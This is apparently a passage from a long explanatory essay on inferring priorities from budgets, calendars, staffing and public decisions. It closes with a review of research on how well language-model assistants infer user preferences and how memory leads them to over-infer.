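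Firms whose chief executives scored one standard deviation closer to the leader pattern on the index had about 7% more sales on average, after allowing for the firm's labour, capital and industry. The firm's needs probably explain some of this, since leaders were more common in large firms and multinationals. But a firm's performance before it appointed an executive did not predict which pattern that person would follow. Productivity rose gradually after firms appointed leaders, and a clear difference took about three years to appear. Bandiera and colleagues take this as evidence that executives themselves affect performance.

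Even if they are right, we can't infer what an executive values from the link with performance. Suppose two executives both want to raise profits. One runs a firm with a faulty production line and spends her week in the factory, while the other runs a firm whose departments don't cooperate and spends his week in large meetings. A third executive might also spend his week in large meetings, but because he enjoys the status, and his firm's profits might rise just as much.

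The study's model supports the first part of this example. It fits the data best when some firms need managers and others need leaders, and an estimated 17% of firms have the wrong kind. Bandiera and colleagues also warn that their data can't separate what executives do from traits such as charisma, so a manager who copied a leader's diary might do worse.

Delegation causes a similar problem. An executive who trusts her finance director may spend only an hour a week on the accounts because her own attention would add little, even though she would drop everything else if the company were about to run out of money.

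### Assistants that learn from calendars

Programs were learning from calendars long before language models. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes an early one called CAP, short for Calendar Apprentice. A secretary at the researchers' workplace began using it in June 1991 to manage a faculty member's meetings. CAP learned rules from past meetings and used them to suggest details of new ones, such as length and location.

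A program can predict these details well without learning which meetings matter. The food charity's director might hold an hour-long staff meeting every Tuesday and have a 15-minute call with her largest funder twice a year. After a few months, a program could predict the length of the staff meeting almost perfectly, but it would be wrong to conclude that she would cancel the call to keep the meeting if the two conflicted.

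*Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences* (Oh and Smith, 2005) came closer to inferring importance by applying Samuelson's idea to meetings. If a user cancels or moves one meeting to make room for another, the program infers that the new meeting is more important. Oh and Smith also assume that the user gave up the least important meeting, so the program ranks that meeting below every other one she could have moved.

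That assumption is often false, because people may move whatever is easiest to move. The director might postpone lunch with her sister, who is free next week and won't mind, to see a salesman who is in town for one day. A cancellation is better evidence than a postponement, so an assistant should check whether the meeting later took place.

Oh and Smith were more careful in designing a program to learn which times of day a user prefers. When the user proposes a meeting time, the program counts a vote for it, weighted by the fraction of her calendar that is still free. If 30 of her 40 slots are full, the proposal counts for a quarter of a vote, because other meetings may already have taken her favourite times. If she refuses a time when she is free, the program counts a full vote against it. It also gives less weight to times she accepts from senior colleagues, since she may be deferring to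 them.

They tested this part with software agents that simulated a four-person organisation. Each calendar got a score between −1 and 1 for how well it suited the user's true preferences. Calendars the program arranged using the learned preferences scored within 0.04 of those it arranged using the true ones. The simulated users deferred to seniority by the same rules the method assumes, so this is good evidence that the method works when people behave as it assumes. Real users may instead accept a bad time because they are tired of exchanging emails about it.

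When the user's calendar is full, when she schedules a meeting is less informative, but which meeting she schedules can be more informative. If she has only one free hour left and gives it to a new volunteer, she has probably passed over something else she wanted to do.

### Comparing two teams

An assistant might look for an organisation's priorities in its staffing plans, which divide employees' time. Suppose a software company has a customer support team and a security team, each with ten people. The security team also has five unfilled posts.

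| | Support | Security |
|---|---|---|
| People in post | 10 | 10 |
| Cost per person | £30,000 | £90,000 |
| Current cost | £300,000 | £900,000 |
| Approved posts | 10 | 15 |
| Cost if every post were filled | £300,000 | £1,350,000 |

The two teams have the same headcount, but security currently costs three times as much as the other team, and its planned cost is four and a half times as much. None of these figures measures how much the company cares about either team's work. Security engineers may cost more simply because few people have their skills.

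To find the marginal trade-off, the assistant needs to know why the five posts are empty. If the company approved them six weeks ago and usually takes four months to hire someone, the current headcount reflects an older plan. If it has advertised them for a year at £90,000 without finding anyone suitable, it wants more engineers than it can get at that salary. In both cases, another engineer is worth at least £90,000 to the company. If it can hire support staff freely, the last one it hired is worth about £30,000, so another engineer is worth at least as much to it as three more support workers.

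The company may also have stopped trying to fill the posts. Managers sometimes keep a vacancy open to save money or protect a budget. An assistant relying on the approved posts would then overestimate how much the company wants more engineers, so it should check whether anyone is still advertising them.

If the posts are still open because the company won't raise its offer, the vacancies also put an upper limit on how much it values another engineer. Suppose the company knows it could fill all five posts by offering £110,000, but would then have to pay its ten existing engineers the same. The new engineers would cost £550,000 and the raises another £200,000, for a total of £750,000, or £150,000 per engineer gained. By leaving the posts empty, the company shows that it values five more engineers at less than £150,000 each on average. An assistant that ignored the raises would set the limit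 at £110,000, which is too low.

The staffing plan suggests that the company values another engineer as much as three to five support workers. This range is much more useful than any of the ratios in the table, but it covers only the next few engineers and doesn't show which team the company would keep if it had to close one.

A small organisation's priorities are harder to infer from its staffing because it often has to hire someone full-time or not at all. If the food charity employs one full-time accountant, it probably thinks the first accountant is worth the salary and a second would not be. But it might need only three days' work a week and have found nobody willing to work part-time. Staff lists also leave out contractors and volunteers, so a food bank with one paid manager and 60 volunteers could appear to put hardly any effort into food.

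A resignation can reveal more than the staffing plan does, because someone then has to decide whether to replace the person who left. If the charity advertises for a new debt adviser the same week but leaves a warehouse job empty for six months, it probably values the adviser's work more relative to the salary. Before concluding this, the assistant should check whether the warehouse job stayed empty because nobody applied.

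## Working out whose priorities a shared budget shows

The food charity spends £500,000 of its £800,000 budget on food, or 62.5%. A board would choose this split if every member wanted it. A board of two trustees who wanted to spend 80% and 20% on food would also choose it if the first had about 71% of the influence.

To see why, suppose that both trustees have logarithmic aims, that the food grant makes no difference, and that the budget is the best one for a weighted average of their aims. If μ is the first trustee's influence, food's share is

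μ × 80% + (1 − μ) × 20%

which comes to 62.5% when μ is 0.708. Neither trustee holds the priorities that the budget displays. The accounts make the last pound look equally valuable in both services, but the first trustee thinks it does 2.4 times as much good in food, and the second thinks it does almost seven times as much good in advice.

More years of accounts won't expose the disagreement while μ stays fixed. The two trustees' combined aims have the same form as one person's, so their budgets would satisfy the consistency axiom however unit costs changed. A change in influence would expose the disagreement. If the first trustee's influence fell to a half, food's share would fall to 50% even though nobody had changed their mind, whereas the same change would have no effect on the united board's budget.

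### Couples with a joint account

Economists have studied this problem most closely in households. They traditionally treated a couple as one shopper with one set of preferences. In 1988 the French economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a *collective* model, in which each partner has their own preferences and the couple settles on some outcome that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. Under standard assumptions, that outcome gives the highest value of

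μ × (first partner's score) + (1 − μ) × (second partner's score)

The model does not specify how the couple bargains, but μ can depend on how much each partner earns, since a partner who could manage alone has more bargaining power.

Suppose Maya, the nurse, moves in with her partner Sam, and they have £1,000 a month left after bills. Maya would like to save 60% of it and Sam 20%. With equal influence and logarithmic aims, they save £400. Then Maya's pay rises by £300 a month and Sam's falls by £300. If the couple decided as one person, only their total income would matter, so they would still save £400. But if the change raises Maya's influence to 75%, they will save £500. An assistant that treated the budget as one person's would wrongly conclude that this person had become keener on saving.

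In the late 1970s, the British government replaced a tax allowance that mostly raised fathers' take-home pay with a cash benefit paid to mothers. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. The collective model predicts this shift if the reform gave mothers more influence, but comparing spending before and after can't rule out every other cause.

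Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested the model with prices instead. Suppose a consistent shopper is given enough extra money to make up for any price rise. If a small rise in bus fares leads them to buy two more cinema tickets for each extra pound on the fare, an equally small rise in ticket prices should lead them to take two more bus trips for each extra pound on the ticket. Couples need not show this symmetry, because a price change can also shift influence between them. In Canadian spending surveys, single people's purchases fitted the symmetry and couples' did not, but the couples' purchases did fit the looser conditions that the collective model implies. The contrast with single people makes this persuasive, since a flaw in the surveys or the method would probably have affected both groups.

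For an assistant that serves only Maya, the joint account is weak evidence of what she wants. Even if it knew she and Sam had equal influence, it could infer from £400 of savings only that their ideal shares average 40%. Maya's could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on Sam's. Watching the account for longer would be of limited help. Chiappori showed in 1992 that an observer who sees both partners' working hours can, under certain assumptions, work out how a couple's division of money changes with their circumstances, but not what the division was to begin with.

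The assistant would learn more about Maya's priorities from what she spends from her own account, or from what she spent before she met Sam. She may also want to keep to the £400 because she and Sam agreed on it. In that case the figure matters to her as a promise, and it would be a mistake to help her move it towards the 60% she would choose alone.

### Agencies that behave as if they had one aim

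A public agency has many more decision-makers than a couple does, and an outsider rarely knows how much influence each one has. One response is to ignore the individuals and look for a single rule that fits the agency's decisions. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, did this for the California Division of Highways, which chose among possible routes for new freeways. He had set out the method a year earlier in a paper with the same main title.

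The American economist Daniel McFadden later won a Nobel prize for his work on choices like these, which are between separate options rather than amounts. His model scores each route on its costs, benefits and other features, then turns the scores into chances of selection with the same kind of formula that Freedman and colleagues used for the shopper and the peanuts. The analyst looks for the weights on those features that make the agency's actual choices most likely. If sparing one more home raises a route's score as much as cutting its construction cost by $50,000, the agency is implicitly willing to pay $50,000 to spare a home.

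McFadden tested what form of cost-benefit calculation fitted the Division's choices, how the Division implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced the routes. He claimed only that the organisation "behaves as if it were following this decision rule". The engineers might never have written the rule down, and each of them might have rejected it.

An "as if" rule is good enough to forecast the next route as long as the same people keep the same influence. It is a poor guide to what anyone at the agency would want if asked, or to what the agency would do after a reorganisation.

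### Votes and railway stations

Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, took a similar approach to the plan for California's high-speed railway. In 2008, 52.6% of voters approved nearly $10 billion of bonds to begin funding it. The authorities had drawn up the plan expecting to put it to a vote, so they had a reason to care where the stations would win support. The study estimates how much they cared in three steps:

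1. A model of travel predicts how much each of 7,866 neighbourhoods would gain from the railway.
2. A comparison of those gains with the 2008 results shows how strongly votes responded. In the typical neighbourhood, an extra gain of between 0.03% and 0.10% of income won one more percentage point of the vote.
3. Hundreds of alternative plans each move one station to a place that had none. For each, the model calculates the change in Californians' total income and in the statewide vote.

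If the planners chose the plan they thought best, they must have thought no alternative was better. Some alternatives would have raised incomes but lost votes. The planners passed these up, which puts a lower limit on the weight they gave to votes. They also passed up alternatives that would have won votes but lowered incomes, such as moving the station in downtown Los Angeles towards Anaheim, which puts an upper limit on that weight.

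Fajgelbaum and colleagues conclude that the planners would have given up about 0.89% of real income for one more percentage point of votes if they believed the 2008 cost forecasts, or 0.14% if they expected costs closer to the gloomier 2022 forecasts. If the planners had put no weight on votes, their best plan would have placed more stations near the centres of Los Angeles and San Francisco, where most people were going to vote yes anyway, and the railway's gross benefits would have been 15% to 25% higher.

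Vote-seeking is a slightly odd explanation because so few votes were at stake. The same calculation implies that the better-placed stations would have lost at most 0.02 percentage points of the statewide vote, which would matter only in a virtual tie. Something else may have kept stations out of the centres. The calculation assumes that moving the stations wouldn't change construction costs, and Fajgelbaum and colleagues say their method's main shortcoming is that it can't account for influences on the planners that researchers can't observe, such as local differences in cost. If suburban land was cheaper, planners who wanted to save money could appear to be seeking votes. The evidence that voters responded to their expected gains is stronger than the evidence about the planners.

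The planner in this study, like McFadden's rule, is a hypothetical stand-in for a long process involving politicians and technical experts. Even if some of them sought votes, they may have done so only because the railway needed voters' approval. An assistant helping the rail authority place a station today, with no referendum ahead, would be wrong to give votes the same weight.

### Finding out who chose what

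A record of who made each decision can separate priorities that the total mixes together. In Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021, the government fixed 90 road and rail projects at the outset, and the transport agencies and regional bodies then added about 150 more. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, compared the projects by net benefit per krona invested. The government's projects averaged 0.45, barely above the average of 0.41 for all 479 candidates, while the later additions averaged 0.91.

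The agencies and regions followed the cost-benefit results fairly closely, while the government's choices were not much better than a random draw. Someone who saw only the combined list, with its average of about 0.74, might wrongly infer a decider with a moderate interest in value for money. Part of the gap between the government and the other deciders may come from timing, because most of the government's projects were left over from the previous plan and many were already under construction. Eliasson and Lundberg had chaired the committee that developed the cost-benefit methods, so they had some stake in finding that planners used them.

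Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015), in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, similarly found that benefit-cost ratios strongly affected the decisions of Swedish civil servants but only weakly affected those of politicians, and then only for small projects. In Norway, neither costs nor benefits seemed to matter. Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, found that costs and benefits made only a marginal difference to how Norway's regional road officials ranked projects, so it isn't safe to assume that officials always base their decisions on them.

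Politicians' motives don't produce a single recognisable pattern either. In both Scandinavian countries, governments tended to favour regions where they already had strong support, whereas the California plan appeared to favour places where votes could still be won.

Outsiders can shape an agency's record too. Resources for the Future's *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency decided between 1975 and 1989 whether to ban 245 food uses of 19 cancer-causing pesticides. The resulting study, *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, found that the agency did weigh risks against benefits, but that a ban was significantly less likely when growers' organisations had sent in comments. The growers may have supplied useful facts or applied pressure. If they applied pressure, some of the weight the agency seemed to give farming reflected the growers'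 priorities rather than its own.

### Staff who depart from the usual rule

The people who carry out a policy also make choices. A homelessness service may intend to help the most vulnerable households first, while its caseworkers are inclined to help those who would benefit most. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can overrule the standard recommendation only a limited number of times. The caseworker's best strategy is to overrule it only when the gain is bigger than the value of saving the chance for later.

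Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two decisions to make. An override gains nothing in half of all cases and 10 on average in the other half, so keeping it for the second decision is worth 5. The caseworker should therefore turn down a gain of 4 on the first decision but accept it on the second. Two identical households would get different treatment, and an observer who didn't know about the limit might try to explain this by how much the service valued each household.

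Pokharel and colleagues then look at placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing using professional judgement, without a scoring formula. As a baseline, the researchers fitted a short decision tree to these placements and counted every departure from its predictions as discretion. In some of those departures, the caseworker may have known something about the household that its 34 recorded features left out.

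When the tree predicted transitional housing for a household, caseworkers were less likely to choose a shelter instead if more people than usual had left transitional housing in the past week. An increase of one standard deviation, or 4.4 departures, went with 19% lower odds of choosing a shelter. So the placements partly reflect recent vacancies. Caseworkers also overrode the tree more often on Mondays, perhaps because they have more freedom at the start of the week, or perhaps because harder cases build up over the weekend.

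The food charity's practice could differ from its policy in the same way. Its trustees might decide that people facing eviction should get debt advice first, while its advisers quietly fit in clients whose debts are quick to clear. If an assistant inferred the trustees' welfare weights from the case files, as Björkegren and colleagues inferred weights from PROGRESA's official ranking, it would pick up some of the advisers' priorities too. It should compare the files with the written policy and ask the advisers about the exceptions.

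### Budgets written for an audience

Some budgets are partly meant to persuade their readers. A charity may want funders to see low overheads, a government may announce money for hospitals before an election, and a company may publicise a large research budget to discourage a rival from entering its market.

Sometimes only the labels are misleading. Suppose the food charity records £40,000 of its director's salary under food, because funders dislike administrative costs. The parcels themselves cost only £460,000, or £23 each instead of £25. At the same split, a £100 advice case would then be worth about 4.3 parcels to the charity, not four. This error is small, but it would be larger in a charity with higher overheads.

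In other cases the money is real but the motive is less obvious. If the charity runs a breakfast club mainly because a big donor likes to visit it, the spending is evidence that the charity values the donor's support, and it may value the breakfasts much less. The spending would help predict fairly well what the charity will do while the donor is around, but would be a poor guide to how it would use money that nobody was watching.

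An assistant with access to the accounts can compare the published budget with what the charity actually spent. A request for funds is especially weak evidence, since an organisation that expects to get less than it asks for has a reason to ask for too much. The assistant can also check whether spending continues once the person it may have been meant to please is gone. If the club closes within a month of the donor's death, the charity was probably running it for the donor.

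### When an organisation has priorities of its own

A shared budget may still show the priorities of the organisation itself. An organisation can adopt priorities through its procedures, even ones that most of its members would not have chosen. Suppose three trustees are deciding whether to expand debt advice, and each would do so only if it works and the charity can afford it.

| | Does advice work? | Can the charity afford it? | Expand it? |
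|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second trustee | Yes | No | No |
| Third trustee | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the charity's rules have the board vote on the two questions and act on the answers, the charity will expand the service even though two of the three trustees are against it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases with this structure in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group can hold views of its own that can't be inferred from its members' views on the same point. If they are right, an assistant that works for the charity should act on the board's decision and not on a poll of the trustees. Similarly, two trustees who wanted 80% and 20% for food may have agreed on the 62.5% under the charity's rules, which would make it the charity's policy even though it is neither trustee's ideal.

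A group's decision procedure doesn't always produce a stable priority. With three trustees and three plans, a majority can prefer the first plan to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The result then depends on the order of the votes, and choosing that order may affect the budget more than any trustee's views on food or advice.

The assistant can tell a policy from a temporary balance of power by looking at what happens when the trustees change. If the trustee who wanted 80% retires and food's share drifts towards 20%, the old figure reflected that trustee's influence. If a new board reviews the split and keeps it, the case for a policy is much stronger. Trustees upholding the split against their own preferences is also good evidence of a policy. For example, when food spending runs over budget, the trustee who wanted more of it might still vote to bring it back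 to 62.5% and give the agreed figure as the reason.

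## How well language models infer priorities, and when they infer too much

The assistants that now read bank records and calendars run on language models. These models can guess someone's priorities without calculating a weight for each one, and researchers have compared such guesses with votes, survey answers and a few real choices.

### Guessing how people would vote

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects to fund from a fixed sum. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) tested whether language models could choose the projects without seeing the votes. They used 24 sets of votes cast by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each set had about 75 voters, 10 or 20 projects and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000.

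Damle and Faltings gave three open models (two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen2.5-72B) each budget in three forms: with the votes, with the votes written as ordinary sentences, and with only the projects and each voter's age, sex and education. They then compared the approval won by each model's chosen projects with the approval won by those of a simple rule, which uses the votes and keeps adding the project with the most approval per dollar. A score of 1 means the model's projects won as much approval as the rule's.

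The models averaged 0.67 with the votes, 0.68 without them and 0.70 with the sentences. They made poor use of the votes, so these similar scores don't show that they could guess what people wanted as well as they could read it. In one run, Llama was told to follow the simple rule but stopped after six projects, having spent $137,000 of the $500,000. Between 20% and 28% of the answers were unusable, for example because they went over budget. The votes did help Qwen, the model that was best at the arithmetic. It scored 0.90 with them and 0.82 without them when the prompt presented the task as an optimisation problem.

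Even 0.82 is hard to interpret, because the main results include no comparison with a rule that ignores preferences, such as funding the cheapest projects first. That rule might score well, since it would fund many projects, most of which would please somebody.

Damle and Faltings also checked the guesses more directly by comparing the top three quarters of projects in the models' predictions with the top three quarters in the real votes. The overlap ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. If this is the share of the top projects in the real vote that the model also put in its top three quarters, a random ranking would average 0.75. The study is therefore weak evidence that models can infer what people want from their age, sex and education.

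### Guessing a trade-off, then correcting it

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses the language model only to make a first guess. The method asks Qwen3-32B what a particular person would pay for an improvement, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A statistical learner, built on a choice model like McFadden's, then revises that guess each time the person makes a choice.

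Suppose the model estimates that a commuter values her time at 30 francs an hour. At that rate, saving 20 minutes is worth 10 francs to her, so the model predicts that she will pay 8 francs more for a train that is 20 minutes faster. If she keeps turning down such trains, the model lowers its estimate.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on 100 people from each of seven datasets. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly before it was given any of that person's choices.

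| | No information | Model's guess from the task alone | Model's guess, given facts about the person | Statistics from other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
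| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

Only the London trips were real choices. In the other six datasets, people picked from options in a survey.

Given facts about the person, the model beat the uninformed method by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, 37 points on the Swiss trip and 40 on the London trip, are overstated because the uninformed method did worse than chance on both. Measured against chance, they are about 27 and 37 points.

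Facts about the person, such as age and income, improved accuracy in only three of the seven datasets and slightly lowered it in the other four. Arcanjo and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from what the model knows about the task, not about the individual. ChatGPT's suggestion that a user could cut back on restaurants relied on the same kind of general knowledge. A small survey could replace such knowledge. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the model's guesses did about as well as a survey of 6 to 40 people.

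An assistant with access to someone's accounts can learn from that person's past choices, but the language model did less well at this. When Arcanjo and colleagues showed it a person's past choices and asked it to predict the next ones directly, it was never significantly better than the statistical learner and was up to 18 points less accurate. On four datasets, it fell further behind as the choices accumulated. An assistant would probably do better to use the language model for the first guess and a statistical program to learn from the transaction record.

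The model also gave ranges that were far too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each trade-off in the Swiss data, then had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the learner could learn from choices at a normal speed. For example, a range of 29 to 31 francs an hour would become 14 to 46.

### Choosing hotel rooms for someone else

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines what models assume when they choose for a user they know nothing about. Each model acted as an assistant and made 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, at prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much extra the model was implicitly willing to pay for each feature. The table compares the results with estimates from a 2015 study of hotel guests.

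| Extra per night, in HK$ | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |
| Free use of a smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |

All three models valued the club and free cancellation more than the guests did, and the view less. Reusens and colleagues treat the guests' figures as a reference point, not as the truth about any user, so the gaps don't prove that the models chose badly. The models' valuations also depended on wording, which is stronger evidence against them. When the researchers cut a line about breakfast and evening cocktails from the club's description, the value the models placed on the club fell by almost half. A longer description of the view at least roughly doubled what the models would pay for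 it. A hotel could exploit this by writing more about whatever it wants to sell.

The researchers also told the models about the user's past choices. Three earlier choices of the cheaper room generally lowered the models' valuations. The value of the club fell for every model, although the value of the view rose. Three earlier choices of the more expensive room multiplied the value of the club by 6 to 10. Each model then behaved as if the user would pay more for club access alone than for the most expensive room on offer.

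Three such choices can't support that conclusion. The researchers had paired the rooms at random, so the more expensive room may also have been the better one, and someone who pays extra for a better room three times still cares about price. The models also inferred too much when a prompt described the user as a student travelling on a budget. Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two did so more than 95% of the time. A real student might well pay a few dollars more for a room they could cancel.

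### Preferences that people never state

People often reveal preferences without stating them. PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether models can infer such preferences from long simulated conversations. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat got 45.6% right when the history was 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and 41.4% at 128,000. Ke and colleagues' own system, LGM, scored 62.9% and 51.9% using a much smaller model. They trained LGM for this kind of task, whereas GPT-5-Chat is a general model, so the comparison shows what special training can add. LGM still got almost half the answers wrong with the longer history.

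LGM stores each past exchange as a set of concepts instead of text, and links the exchanges that share concepts with the new question. In one example from another benchmark, a user chooses a salad over three dishes that contain dairy and explains only that the salad suits their dietary needs. The user later asks for an indulgent dessert. LGM avoided dairy, while three rival systems suggested something that contained it. The inference is possible because the record includes the dishes the user rejected, which a bank statement would leave out.

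*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with Meta data on more than a million real responses to social media posts. To protect privacy, Meta pooled the records of about ten similar people at a time and drew artificial users from each pool. Nearly two thirds of the responses are skips, which are weak evidence of dislike because people also scroll past things when they are busy.

Jiang and colleagues therefore require a lot of repetition before they infer a lasting preference. A deliberate action such as a like earns one point, and a passive one such as a lingering view earns half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points from deliberate actions or 50 points from passive ones, the equivalent of 100 lingering views. A short-term interest needs only three points.

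In one test from Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, a model ranks 16 posts, one of which the user later responded to positively. The correct answer comes from the user's behaviour, not from a description of the user. Jiang and colleagues report that this kind of ranking was especially hard for current systems. The benchmark's other tests are further from reality because GPT-5.5 invented many of the users' personal details, including their careers and private conversations.

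Only the London trips and Meta's records show real allocations. The trips show how people divided time and money, and Meta's records show how they divided attention. The Mechanical Turk data recorded votes, the other six choice datasets recorded survey answers, and the hotel users were invented. None of these researchers gave a model a household's bank statement or a charity's accounts and checked its conclusions with the people concerned. They also used models older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

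### The skipped trip and the children's party

*Over-inference* means attributing to someone a value that the evidence doesn't support, or applying a value they do hold where it doesn't belong. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once decided against an expensive trip to Las Vegas. The user is later planning a child's birthday party and tells the assistant that budget is not a concern, adding "I just want the kids to have a blast." The assistant cites the Las Vegas decision and suggests a cheap party.

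The assistant has ignored what the user just told it, but its inference would be weak even without that remark. People also skip trips because they dislike the place or can't get time off work. Someone who did skip the trip to save money has more left for other things, so they might even spend generously on the party.

Liu and colleagues call this *unsupported inference*. It is one of nine errors in their benchmark, which they sort into three families.

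| Family | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little use | Complete omission | A user's daughter has a severe peanut allergy, and the assistant recommends a gym's nutrition station without mentioning it |
| | Partial omission | A user wants an Android-compatible gift for under $80, and the assistant suggests compatible ones costing $129 to $249 |
| | Explicit violation | A nurse with irregular shifts can't commit to fixed times, and the assistant recommends a structured programme |
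| Too much use | Irrelevant use | A user refuses to see tribute bands, and the assistant brings this up when recommending a restaurant |
| | Scope leakage | A user gives no holiday refunds to her own rental guests, and the assistant brings this up when she asks about a restaurant's cancellation policy |
| | Unsupported inference | A user once skipped a costly trip, and the assistant plans a cheap party |
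| Misapplied information | Outdated use | A user who wanted an online course now accepts a partly in-person one, and the assistant still insists on online |
| | Over-dominance | A user would like a female doctor "if possible", and the assistant puts this ahead of her urgent need and her need for privacy |
| | Underweighting | A user must collect her daughter by 5:30, and the assistant mentions this but suggests starting several other tasks |

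An assistant could make many of these errors when inferring priorities from an allocation. Suppose it learns from the food charity's accounts that the director always buys the cheapest parcels, and then recommends the cheapest debt adviser. That would be scope leakage if she economises on parcels only because all the suppliers sell the same tins. It would also be outdated use if she economised only while the charity was short of money and the shortage is now over.

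Liu and colleagues' benchmark tests whether language models can spot mistakes in answers. They had another model write the faulty answers on purpose, so the benchmark doesn't show how often assistants make each mistake.

### How memory changes unrelated answers

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an assistant infers too much when it keeps a long-term memory of its user. The researchers wrote 1,700 questions for 20 simulated users and gave them to six models, with and without memory. Some questions had nothing to do with the user; for example, someone who often talks about cooking might ask how two web protocols differ. Others invited the model to agree with a false belief. The largest group tested whether the model kept giving similar answers to different questions about the same interest. Higher scores mean less misuse of personal information.

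Adding memory lowered the overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory and 40.5 with MemU, one of the four memory systems tested. On the unrelated questions alone, its score fell from 99.9 to 38.0.

These figures don't mean users would be better off without memory. A model that remembers nothing about a user can't bring up the user's hobbies, so it gets almost full marks on unrelated questions without having to use any judgement. The questions about repetition make up just over half the benchmark, and similar answers to related questions are not always a fault. But the cooking enthusiast gained nothing from hearing about cooking again, and scores on questions like that one dropped very sharply.

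Memory can also affect what an assistant does. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use software tools. The agents had stored personal traits, such as being impatient or cost-conscious, and then had to choose settings for an unrelated task, including whether to check the data first, keep a log or wait for approval. In the food charity example, an assistant that had noticed the director's thrift might run the payroll without a paid check of the staff's bank details.

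Across six models, the agents chose unsuitable settings in an average of about 39% of cases without memory and 61% to 76% with it, depending on the memory system. The paper's introduction puts the rate without memory at 5.1%, which doesn't match its results table. By the table's figures, memory made these errors about 1.5 to 2 times as common, whereas a 5.1% baseline would make the increase more than tenfold.

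Reading a model's answers may not reveal this problem. GPT-5.1 brought irrelevant memories into only about 2% of its written answers, compared with more than 70% for the small model Qwen3-8B. But memory raised GPT-5.1's rate of unsuitable settings from 29% to between 37% and 49%.

### Causes and remedies

Part of the explanation is how memory systems search. A typical system turns the question and each stored memory into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If *q* is the list for the question and *m* is the list for a memory, their similarity is

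*S* = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| × |*m*|)

The system ranks the memories by *S* and passes a fixed number of them to the language model, so it passes some even when none is relevant. Hu and colleagues found that many of the memories retrieved for unrelated questions had low similarity to those questions.

High similarity can't show whether a preference carries over from one situation to another, either. A search would probably connect the skipped trip and the birthday party because both involve spending on leisure, but a preference about one may not apply to the other.

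Once the memories reached the models, they had a strong influence. Hu and colleagues measured *attention*, roughly how heavily a model draws on each piece of text when producing the next word. Relative to their length, the memories received more than twice as much attention as the question. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that attention caused the errors.

Hu and colleagues also found that more elaborate memory systems, which summarise information about a user, tended to do worse than simple ones that retrieve passages of old conversations. One possible reason is that summaries leave out the circumstances of a user's choices. If a summary reduces "skipped Las Vegas because the flights clashed with a wedding" to "careful with money", it drops the details that made the memory hard to misuse, and what remains could seem relevant to any purchase.

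Hu and colleagues tested remedies that work after the search for memories. Some prompt the model to consider whether each memory is relevant, and others condense the memories first. With GPT-4o-mini, the most effective remedies raised scores on OP-Bench by up to 20%, but lowered scores on a test of remembering long conversations by up to 8.5%. Others left recall about the same and raised OP-Bench scores by no more than 6.7%. None brought OP-Bench scores close to what they were without memory.

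Zhang and colleagues report a better trade-off with MemGate, a small filter between the memory store and the language model. It processes each memory together with the question and gives less weight to the parts of the memory that don't suit the task, before the system ranks the memories again. They trained it on 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a question with one suitable and one unsuitable memory. In OpenClaw, a personal agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the filter cut the rate of irrelevant memories in answers from 27.0% to 3.5% and slightly improved recall, from 38.9 to 40.8. These results are promising, but they come from the filter's designers.

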